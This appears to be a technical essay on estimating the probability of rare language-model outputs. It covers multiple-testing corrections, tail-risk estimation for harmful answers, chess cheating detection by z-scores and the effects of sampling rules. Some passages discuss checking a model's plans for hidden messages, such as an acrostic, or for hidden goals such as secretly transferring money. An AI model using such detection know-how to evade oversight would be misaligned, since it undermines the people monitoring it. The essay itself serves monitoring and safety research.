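A sceptic can object that every sequence belongs to some rare class, even if it is the only member. Theis considers a test for the pattern 0101…01, which a nearly fair coin has almost no chance of producing. Someone who ran one such test for every possible sequence would reject every result. Similarly, a reader who studies a model's plan long enough will find something about it that hardly any other plan shares.

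The objection is sound, but the reader can meet it either by fixing the class before seeing the output or by adjusting the class's probability for the length of its description. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) explains the second method using the Bonferroni correction, a standard statistical adjustment for running many tests at once. An event that takes 100 bits to describe is one of about 2¹⁰⁰ events that are no harder to describe. If its probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the reader multiplies by 2¹⁰⁰ and treats the evidence as 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. An event with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ and a 1,000-bit description comes out at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it is stronger evidence despite its longer description.

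Suppose a reader notices that the first letters of the eight paragraphs in a model's travel plan spell PASSWORD. If each letter had one chance in 16 of appearing where it did, independently of the others, the probability of this coincidence is 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. But the reader would have been just as struck by any other eight-letter word, and there are around 2¹⁵ of those. The word could also have appeared in the last letters of the paragraphs, the first letters of the sentences or half a dozen similar places, which adds a factor of about 2³. Allowing for all these alternatives raises the probability by a factor of 2¹⁸, to about 2⁻¹⁴, or one in 16,000. That is still surprising in a single document, but not if the reader has searched through 16,000 of them.

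Someone who had named both the word and the place before opening the document could keep all 32 bits. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) argues that the class can be chosen even after the outcome, but it must be chosen without any information about that outcome. If one person draws a card and someone who has had no contact with them then names it correctly, this is as surprising as a successful prediction. To judge a plan fairly, an evaluator can therefore ask a colleague who has seen only the request to list the kinds of plan that would be worth noting.

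Not every class has to be on such a list. People who see a supposedly fair coin land heads 1,000 times stop believing that it is fair, even if they never considered this outcome beforehand. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) defends this reasoning by combining all the simple, very improbable events into one large event. Anyone could have specified this event in advance, and it is still improbable as long as "simple" means having a description much shorter than the number of tosses.

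### Choosing the level of description

Penalizing the description prevents cheating, but it doesn't determine how broad a plan should be. "Travels to Lisbon by train" covers far more texts than "takes the night train on 12 May and asks for a window seat", so it is more probable. Which description is right depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a model's plans use trains more often than planes needs the first, while a railway company may need the second.

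People constantly group things this way, often without noticing. They think of sand rather than individual grains, and they remember how many heads came up but not the order. They make mistakes when they judge a group by the probability of one member and forget how many members the group has.

Short answers can often be treated as the same if they have the same meaning. Researchers use semantic entropy to detect when a language model is guessing. They sample several answers to the same question, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten answers to "Who wrote this novel?" all have different wordings, but eight name the same author, one names a second author and one names a third. The entropy over the ten wordings is 3.32 bits, which suggests that the model is very unsure, but the entropy over the three meanings is 0.92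 bits. The other 2.4 bits come from the eight different ways of naming the first author, which don't matter to someone who wants the name.

Long plans are harder to group because two of them rarely imply each other in every detail. Someone has to decide which details count, such as who receives the money, what gets deleted and who is told. A person or a second model can then sort the plans by those details, though any sorting mistakes will affect the probabilities.

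It also makes sense to check plans at more than one level. A text can look normal token by token but bizarre in summary, like the uniformly kind review. A plan can also have an ordinary summary, such as "won the game" or "arrived safely", but get there by steps that no person would take. To check both levels, one could measure the surprisal of the tokens, then sample many plans from the base model, summarise each in a fixed format, and count how often the summary in question appears. How well this would work is uncertain, because a summary that people find weird may not be rare among the base model's plans.

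### Estimating the probability of a plan that never turns up

If p(A) is not too small, the simplest way to estimate it is to sample from the base model and count the samples that fall in A. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if a set has a probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a member of it at least once. For the dinner plan, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it would take about 30 billion. If a thousand samples contain no example, we can conclude only that p(A) is probably below 0.003.

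Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing samples from a different policy, π, that produces A more often, and then correcting for the difference:

p(A) = average over samples from π of [ p(x)/π(x) if x is in A, and 0 otherwise ]

Suppose π produces the dinner plan half the time and divides this probability equally among its 10²⁰ wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 5 × 10⁻²¹ under π and 10⁻³⁰ under p, so its weight is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Half of the samples have this weight and the others count as zero, which gives the correct average of 10⁻¹⁰. But if π used only half of the wordings, the same calculation would give 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and we could not detect the error from the samples. The method also requires a policy that has moved far enough from the base model to make a rare plan common.

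Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful answers. The set A contained every answer that an automated judge rated as harmful. To obtain π, they shifted each model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests and compared the estimates with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully, but over 10,000 ordinary samples per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

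Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in a simpler setting. They used small models with one, two or four layers and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of Python code or English words. The models always chose their most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. For each combination of model and input type, Wu and Hilton picked 256 output tokens whose probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to estimate these probabilities by counting how often each token appeared.

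Two forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that lead to the target token, gave the best estimates, followed by a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, the searches often find no suitable input and return zero, while the extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, because the behaviour that worries people probably involves long chains of steps, such as forming and carrying out a plan.

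In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt in the small set, they find the probability that the model responds with the behaviour in question. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend it to predict the highest probability in the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

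Most of these forecasts used the probability of one fixed sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate it. Jones and colleagues point out that this misses the same instructions with the ingredients in a different order. In a smaller experiment, they therefore sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted every answer that contained a keyword. The highest probabilities often followed the expected line here too. But a keyword is a rough definition of A, since it also appears in answers that mention a substance to warn against it.

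In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories produces a rare kind of complete text, one that is very hard to read. Their method starts with a 100-token story, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text, and repeats the process many times. Because the researchers know how strongly the rule favours such text, they can correct for it afterwards, as in importance sampling.

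With about 400 million generated tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million ordinary samples could with a similar number of tokens. The researchers expect its estimates for the rarest texts to be right only to within an order of magnitude. Some of the hardest stories to read repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet the model gave them high probabilities, which makes them a clear example of a rare class whose members are individually probable.

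Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to divide it into stages. If one in ten outputs reaches the first stage, and one in ten of those reaches each next stage, the probability of reaching the tenth is 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 samples per stage, estimating it takes 10,000 samples instead of tens of billions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used stages to study extremely long and repetitive answers from twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers generated the prompts from random numbers, and they caution that their probabilities apply to those artificial prompts and not to ordinary use.

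The choice of prompts can matter more than the method of estimation. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. A check with 10,000 samples could not confirm the first estimate, but ordinary counting could confirm the second. Any statement of p(A) should therefore name both the model and the prompt or collection of prompts.

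Methods that work in stages or favour certain texts also need a score for how close an output is to A. If A is defined by length or reading difficulty, that measure can serve as the score. A plan such as "secretly transfer the money" usually has no such ready-made score, since most outputs contain no part of it. Dorman and colleagues recommend building a substitute score that rises gradually and correlates well with the behaviour of interest. For a plan, this score might count how many of the necessary steps a text contains.

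## A worked example: chess games made of ordinary moves

Chess is convenient for trying out these calculations because each position allows a short list of legal moves, players have recorded billions of games, and some programs estimate how likely a person is to play each move. Chess officials also face this question when they look for cheating, because a player who secretly follows a computer may make only moves that an honest player could have found.

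### Programs that predict human moves

Most chess engines look for the strongest move. Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), predicts the move a person would play. Its neural network is modelled on that of the engine AlphaZero but was trained on games between people. Maia doesn't search through possible continuations, because searching tended to make its predictions worse. The researchers trained nine versions, each on games between players of a different strength.

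In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model. It uses the current position and both players' ratings, which measure playing strength, to assign a probability to every possible move. They trained it on 169 million games from the website Lichess. In tests, its most probable move matched the person's move 53.25 percent of the time, averaged over three bands of strength.

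The largest version of Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matched 57.1 percent of players' moves on a different test set, where Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent. That set came from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced Allie, a model that treats a game as a language model treats text, with 1,968 possible moves as its vocabulary. Allie matched 55.7 percent of moves, and the general-purpose language model GPT-3.5 matched 53.7 percent. No program could get close to 100 percent, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

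Accuracy depends only on the first choice, so calculating the surprisal of a game also requires the perplexity. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2 without defining the term, and in their introduction they give it as "4.07 bits". But perplexity has no unit, and a surprisal of 4.07 bits per move would be implausibly high. A crude predictor could give its first choice a probability of 53 percent, be right that often, and divide the remaining probability equally among 30 other moves. Its average surprisal would be only 3.3 bits.

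If 4.07 is a perplexity in the usual sense, the surprisal is log₂ 4.07, or 2.03 bits per move. The results for Maia-3 support this reading. Monroe and colleagues report an average loss of 1.387 on the moves for a smaller version with 5 million parameters. They don't state the unit, but researchers normally measure this loss in nats, which would make the perplexity 4.0.

### An ordinary game and a fully predictable one

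A step in a chess game is one half-move, by White or Black. According to *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (2014), the average recorded game grew from 75 half-moves in 1970 to 85 in 2014, so a game with 40 moves by each player is normal in length. At 2.03 bits per half-move, its 80 half-moves total 162 bits of surprisal. The model therefore gives a typical game of this length a probability of about one in 6 × 10⁴⁸.

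Suppose instead that every half-move is the predictor's first choice. If each has a 57.1 percent chance of being played, the probability of the whole game is 0.571⁸⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

| Game of 80 half-moves | First choices | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human game | about 46 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 162 bits |
| Every half-move a first choice | 80 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 65 bits |

The predictable game is about 10²⁹ times as probable as any one typical game, but it is as atypical as the coin's run of all heads. Typical games have 46 first choices, give or take 4, while the predictable game has 80, which is nearly eight standard deviations above the average.

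Both calculations use the same average value for every half-move, as if the half-moves were independent. This simplification barely affects the estimate of 162 bits, because expected surprisals add up whether or not the steps depend on one another.

It matters more for the run of first choices, where the estimate can be too high or too low. Moves are easier to predict in some positions than in others. If the chance of a match is 90 percent in half the positions and 24.2 percent in the other half, the average is still 57.1 percent, but the probability of 80 matches falls to about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

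Differences between players have the opposite effect. If half of all games are between players who match the predictor 65 percent of the time and half are between players who match it 49.2 percent of the time, the average is again 57.1 percent. But the probability that a randomly chosen game consists only of first choices is now about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the more predictable players raise it.

A game that follows first choices could also reach positions where the next move is obvious. Allie predicted 92 percent of the moves that repeated a position for the third time and 87 percent of pawn promotions. If the average chance of a match in such a game were 90 percent, the whole game would have a probability of about one in 5,000. The figure of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ is therefore a rough guide, and calculating the exact value would require running the predictor through a game made of its own first choices.

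Monroe and colleagues found direct evidence that human moves depend on earlier ones. In chess, the current position and a few details such as castling rights are enough to choose a good move. Yet giving the small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions as well raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 54.0 to 55.4 percent. Giving it 31 earlier positions did not improve accuracy further. The researchers suggest that players form plans and reveal weaknesses, which makes their later moves easier to predict.

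### How quickly a game becomes new

The tests of Maia-2 and Maia-3 left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which are easier to predict because players memorise openings. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, counted how often each opening sequence occurred in a database of 1.4 million games. The count for any sequence equals the total number of games multiplied by the fraction of players who chose each half-move in turn. This is the chain rule with observed frequencies in place of a model's probabilities.

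The curve that Blasius and Tönjes fitted to these fractions implies an average surprisal of one bit per half-move early in the game, about half as much as later. If the first ten half-moves average one bit, the estimate for a 40-move game drops only from 162 to 152 bits.

At one bit per half-move, the number of games sharing a sequence also typically halves at every step. Of 1.4 million games, about 340 remain after 12 half-moves and about one after 20. Blasius and Tönjes found that after 12 half-moves, 80 percent of games still followed the most popular 23 percent of sequences. Beyond about 15 half-moves, most games follow sequences that few other games share.

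A larger database delays this only slightly. Under a formula that Blasius and Tönjes derive, the depth at which rare sequences take over grows only with the logarithm of the number of games. The blog post *How much can AI memorize chess?* (2023) puts the Lichess database at 5 billion games, about 3,600 times as many, but the depth rises under the formula only from 15 to 23 half-moves.

The same post reports that in 2019, when the database held 500 million games, it contained 21.5 billion different positions, 76 percent of which had occurred only once. That is about 33 one-off positions per game, or nearly half of an average game on the site. Since different move orders can lead to the same position, sequences of moves become unique even earlier. A chess official therefore learns nothing from a game being new, and to detect cheating has to check whether the moves resemble an engine's.

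### Engine moves in human games

Tang and colleagues also measured how often players chose the same move as an engine. The match rate was 36 to 45 percent for three versions of Stockfish and 40 to 49 percent for three versions of Leela, an open-source counterpart to AlphaZero. Stronger players matched the engines more often. Engines and people both play to win, so they often choose the same move, and a single engine-like move is almost no evidence of cheating.

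A player who matches the engine's move 45 percent of the time has a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴ of matching it 40 times in a row. But a cheat may choose to follow the engine on only some moves, so officials need a method that can also detect a moderate excess of matches.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed a widely discussed method. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, sets out the main calculation:

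1. Have a strong engine evaluate the reasonable moves in each position.
2. Convert these values into the probability that a player with a given rating would choose each move.
3. Leave out the first eight moves of the game, repeated positions, and positions where one side's advantage is worth more than three pawns.
4. Add up the probabilities p₀ of the engine's first choice over the remaining positions. The sum is the expected number of matches.
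5. Calculate the standard deviation, which is √Σ p₀(1 − p₀).
6. Subtract the expected number of matches from the actual number and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the z-score.

For the second step, the method makes the probability of each move a power of the best move's probability:

pᵢ = p₀ᵃ, with a = e^((δ/s)ᶜ)

Here δ measures how much worse the move is than the best one, and s and c describe the skill of players with that rating. If the best move has a probability of 0.5 and another move has a = 2, the other move has a probability of 0.25. The exponent has a minus sign in Regan's 2012 draft, but that must be a slip, since it would make worse moves more probable than the best one.

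The method gives little weight to obvious moves. If a player has only one sensible way to recapture a piece, p₀ is close to 1, so playing that move raises the expected and actual numbers of matches by almost the same amount. In a game full of forced moves, a player can match the engine on almost every move and still have an ordinary z-score.

A fixed limit on the match rate would work badly because the rate varies with a player's strength and style. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) gives an average match rate of 45.8 percent for players rated 2000 and 57.8 percent for those rated 2800, the level of the world's best. When Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979, Tal had the highest match rate there, 61.6 percent, and Karpov had the lowest, 49.9 percent. Regan's model predicted 56.8 percent for Tal and 51.0 percent for Karpov, based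 on the positions each of them faced.

At a tournament in 2012, the grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched 69.1 percent of the engine's moves but scored only 3.5 points out of 9. Regan's model predicted that a player rated 2700 would match 61.7 percent in the same positions, so the kind of games Le played accounted for much of his high rate.

### A worked z-score

An invented player rated 2400 has an expected match rate of 51.8 percent, according to Regan's table. Over nine games with 30 relevant moves each, or 270 moves in total, the expected number of matches is 0.518 × 270, or about 140. If every position has the same p₀, the standard deviation is √(270 × 0.518 × 0.482), or 8.2.

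If the player matches the engine 173 times, the z-score is (173 − 139.9)/8.2, or about 4.0. Honest players would match it at least this often about once in 37,000 such performances. The evidence is 33 extra matches, fewer than four per game. No particular move is suspicious, because players at this level choose the engine's move about half the time.

However, this calculation assumes that the moves are independent, and Regan acknowledges that plans extending over several moves violate this assumption. If a player's matches tend to cluster, large totals occur by chance more often than the formula predicts. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan (2022) therefore lowers z-scores by 10 to 15 percent, an adjustment he checked with millions of trials on resampled games. In the example, lowering the z-score by 12.5 percent gives about 3.5, a probability of roughly one in 5,000.

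### From a z-score to a verdict

An honest player has a one in 5,000 chance of scoring this high. The chance that this player is honest is a different number, because it also depends on how common cheating is. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, estimates that one in 5,000 to one in 10,000 players cheat in person, and one in 50 to one in 200 cheat online.

Suppose that 50,000 people play in person and one in 5,000 cheats. There are then ten cheaters, and about ten honest players will reach the same z-score by chance. Even if the test catches every cheater, about half of the players it flags are innocent. If one in 100 players cheats, as may happen online, there are 500 cheaters and still about ten honest players with such a score, so a flagged player is very probably guilty.

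These figures assume that the tests flag every cheat. If they flag only one in ten, the in-person test flags one cheat for every ten honest players, and the online test flags five cheats for every honest player. In his 2022 talk, Regan argues that a less sensitive test leaves the odds unchanged, because the chance of flagging a brilliant honest player generally falls too. His argument doesn't hold if the z-scores are accurate for honest players, because their chance of reaching a given score then doesn't depend on how many cheats the test catches.

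The number of players tested also matters. In a tournament with 500 honest players, the chance that at least one reaches the one-in-5,000 level is about one in ten. An official who tests everyone and looks only at the highest score makes the same mistake as a reader who searches thousands of documents for a hidden word.

Because of these problems, Regan generally wants a z-score of about 5 before treating the statistics as sufficient on their own. Honest players reach that score about once in 3.5 million performances. He reports that the international chess federation, FIDE, accepts a z-score of 2.5 if there is also physical evidence. Finding a phone on a player helps because few honest players would carry one during a game. Green sneakers may be just as rare, but they have nothing to do with cheating, and an official who counted them as evidence after seeing the games would be choosing the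 class to fit the suspect.

Independent kinds of evidence can also support one another. Suppose the quality of a player's moves gives a z-score of 3.5, and their mouse clicks and timing on an online platform give another 3.5. Neither result would be enough alone, but if the two are independent and given equal weight, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5)/√2, or about 4.95.

A normal z-score doesn't prove that a player is honest. TIME reports that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, suspected Hans Niemann of cheating, and that organisers of a tournament in St. Louis asked Regan to examine Niemann's recent games. Regan found that the results were within the expected range for Niemann's rating but did not claim that this exonerated him.

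Occasional cheating is hard to detect from the total number of moves that match an engine's. If the invented player consulted an engine on ten of the 270 moves, in positions of average difficulty, this would add about five matching moves and raise the z-score by 0.6, though those ten moves could decide several games.

### Move 37

The most famous computer move in Go, by contrast, was improbable on its own. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished commentators and helped it win. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of this move being played at one in 10,000. That is a surprisal of 13.3 bits, so someone checking the game move by move could have noticed it immediately.

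Checking only the total could easily miss such a move. If the surprisal of each half-move in the 80-step game has a standard deviation of about 2 bits and the steps are uncorrelated, the total has a standard deviation of about 18 bits, so one unexpected step of 13 bits would be well within the normal variation. In contrast, for the player with 33 extra engine matches, only the total is unusual.

The sequence leading up to move 37 was probably new too, but this was unremarkable. In *Moves to Unique Game*, Kierulf (2017) compared nearly 90,000 professional games and found that half were unique by about the 12th move.

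When AlphaGo chose move 37, more than 300 points on the board were empty. If 300 of them each had a probability of one in 10,000, players would choose one of those points 3 percent of the time, so playing some move that unlikely need not be rare. Move 37 stood out because it was both improbable and very strong. Humans can play such moves too. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, which Google DeepMind also puts at one in 10,000.

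### Where plans differ from chess games

In chess, everyone can agree on whether two moves are the same, because a position typically has only a few dozen legal moves and each has a standard name. A written plan can express the same step in many ways, so the analyst has to group the wordings before counting. Chess has a milder form of this problem in strategy, since a player can attack the same side of the board with several sequences of moves.

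The goal of chess is also known in advance. Engines can rank moves by how much they help a player win, so an official knows before the game which moves a cheat is likely to choose. The steps of a plan usually have no comparable ranking. If a retrained model favours an unknown goal, an analyst may not know which choices to count, and could find nothing by testing for the wrong goal. Chess officials can also compare a player's games with those of many honest players with the same rating.

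Finally, a chess player chooses only half of the steps. In a game with 80 half-moves, the opponent makes 40 and may steer the game into strange positions the player would never have sought. Regan's method therefore compares the player's choices with what other people would do in the same positions. An AI agent likewise receives messages from users and results from software tools. When evaluating its plan, an analyst should condition on these inputs but count only the steps the agent chose.

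## What sampling rules applied at each step do to the whole sequence

Software that runs a language model usually adjusts the model's probabilities at each position, making unlikely tokens rarer or excluding them. Each token in the result is ordinary, but the complete text can be one that the model would almost never produce with its original probabilities.

### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

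A temperature setting, written τ, raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, and rescaling gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature close to 0 amounts to greedy choice, which always takes the most likely token.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual threshold. In its examples, the token "4" may have a 99 percent probability after "2 + 2 =", so nucleus sampling keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 50 also keeps 49 wrong answers. After "I enjoy eating", nucleus sampling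 may keep more than 50 foods. Aboulalaâ describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed chat systems, typically after a temperature adjustment.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because they distrusted the tail of GPT-2's predictions, where tens of thousands of rare tokens together received too much probability. Their tests with GPT-2 Large also covered these settings:

| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Passages that end in a repeated phrase |
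|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Nucleus sampling came closest to the perplexity of human text. Judged by average surprisal alone, text from the nucleus looks normal.

### A text with no unusual token

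Suppose every nucleus holds exactly 90 percent of the probability. When the base model samples freely, each token has a 90 percent chance of coming from the nucleus, whatever came before. The probability that 100 tokens all do so is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. For 1,000 tokens it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

A 100-token sample drawn without truncation would contain about ten tokens from outside the nucleus, give or take three. A text with none is unusual in the same way as a long series of biased coin flips with no tails. Checking for such tokens is a fair test because an observer can specify this property before seeing the text.

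In practice, the total probability of a nucleus is often above the threshold, because the last token added usually pushes the total past it. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the nucleus therefore contains only "is" and has a total probability of 0.96.

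Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen3-8B was below 0.01 at about half of positions, which is possible only if one token has more than 99.8 percent of the probability. The nucleus excludes almost no probability at those positions. If the nucleus held 90 percent of the probability at the most uncertain fifth of positions and all of it elsewhere, the base model would choose only tokens in the nucleus for 100 tokens about 12 percent of the time, but for 1,000 tokens only about once in 1.4 billion attempts. One could replace this estimate with a measurement by recording how much probability the nucleus holds at each step and multiplying the values together.

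Human writers sometimes use words that nucleus and top-k sampling exclude. Both rules give most tokens a probability of exactly zero at each step, so a single excluded word makes a whole human passage impossible under the rule. Holtzman and colleagues scored each sampling method by how hard its output was to distinguish from human text, using the text's probability and people's ratings. Nucleus and top-k sampling at first scored almost zero because of these excluded words, although people favoured their output. To get usable scores, the researchers had to mix a tenth of the original probabilities back in.

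Nucleus sampling can still be a good way to generate text. If much of the tail consists of the model's errors, removing it takes the text further from the base model but closer to what people write. But the rule also removes good words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* points out that "was" is a reasonable word after "My name", yet the nucleus excludes it because the probability of "is" alone exceeds the threshold.

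The threshold does limit how much the rule can raise a text's probability. Rescaling multiplies each token's probability by at most 1/0.9, so a text of 100 tokens becomes at most about 38,000 times as probable as under the base model. Top-k has no comparable limit. If the 40 most likely tokens at some position have only 20 percent of the probability between them, each becomes five times as probable in a single step.

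### Sharpening each step and sharpening the whole

Lowering the temperature at each step makes likely tokens more likely, but it can make the most likely sequence less likely. Consider a source with two steps. The first step is a with probability 0.4 or b with probability 0.6. After a there is one possible continuation, and after b there are three equally likely ones. The sequence that starts with a is therefore the most likely, with probability 0.4 compared with 0.2 for each of the others, but lowering the temperature reduces its probability because it makes b more likely at the first step.

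Greedy choice takes b and ends with a sequence of probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, although the sequence through a has probability 0.4. The table shows the effect of squaring the probabilities and then rescaling them, either at each step or once over complete sequences.

| Outcome | Base model | Squaring each step | Squaring whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence through a | 40% | 31% | 57% |
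| Each sequence through b | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| All sequences through b together | 60% | 69% | 43% |

Squaring each step, which is the same as a temperature of 0.5, makes the most probable sequence less probable than it was before.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two operations differ in general. Their target is the power distribution, in which the probability of a complete sequence x is proportional to p(x)^α, with α greater than 1. They compare it with a temperature of 1/α as follows:

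1. By the chain rule, the probability of reaching a given token is the sum of the probabilities of all complete sequences that pass through it.
2. A low temperature raises this sum to the power α. For b, that gives (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36.
3. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete sequence to the power α and then adds up the results. For b, that gives 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12.
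4. Both methods give a a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so a loses to b under the low temperature and beats it under the power distribution.

The gap between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution grows with the number of continuations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two distributions can be almost completely disjoint even for sequences of two tokens. In one case of the paper's construction, the first token is either a, which has probability 1/11 and a single continuation, or b, which has probability 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling chooses a about 1 percent of the time, while sampling from the power distribution chooses it about 99 percent of the time.

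*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) expresses the difference as a correction to the low-temperature rule. It multiplies each candidate token's weight by a look-ahead factor, the sum of the probabilities of all its possible continuations, each raised to the power α. In the two-step example, the factor is 1 for a and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for b, which reduces b's weight from 0.36 to 0.12. The two rules are the same at the last token because nothing follows it.

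They also give an example of why this could matter for reasoning. A model answering a simple sum either plans with probability 0.4 and is then right 95 percent of the time, or guesses with probability 0.6 and is right 55 percent of the time. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71 percent of the time. A temperature of 1/4 raises this to 74 percent, although the model guesses more often. Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 makes the model plan more often and raises it to 86 percent.

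### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

Computing the look-ahead factor exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when only the ratios of its probabilities are available. Their version, with α = 4, works like this:

1. Let the base model write a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
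2. Pick a random position in the text so far, delete everything from there on, and let the model write a new ending of the same length.
3. Divide p(new text)^α by p(old text)^α. Multiply the result by the probability of generating the old ending and divide it by the probability of generating the new one.
4. If the result is at least 1, keep the new text. Otherwise, keep it with a probability equal to the result.
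5. After ten such attempts, add another block and repeat, up to 3,072 tokens.

With enough attempts, the output would follow the power distribution. Karan and Du compared it with models trained by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on mathematics problems. The tests were competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Two of their three models gave these percentages of correct answers:

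| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
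| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics with the Qwen model and beat it on programming. But most of the gain came from the low temperature, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500 with Qwen. With the Phi model, power sampling beat reinforcement learning by almost 60 points on programming, in large part because reinforcement learning had made that model worse at programming.

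Some of the scores for ordinary sampling are also uncertain. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0 percent on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B, while Karan and Du report 32.9 percent for the same model. Power sampling raised the score by 12 points in one study and 29 in the other.

Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical mathematics answer. Running time increases by a larger factor, because each attempt can start only after the previous one finishes. Azizi and colleagues measured a 28-fold increase with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

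Their own method generates many candidate texts in parallel at a temperature of 1/α. At each step it multiplies a candidate's weight by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α. This sum is large when the model is confident and small when it spreads probability over many tokens. In the two-step example with α = 2, candidates that begin with b lose two thirds of their weight at the second step, which raises the weighted share of a from 31 percent to the correct 57 percent. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the program copies them and drops the others. The method took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling and scored 71.5 percent on MATH500, against 70.6 percent for Metropolis–Hastings.

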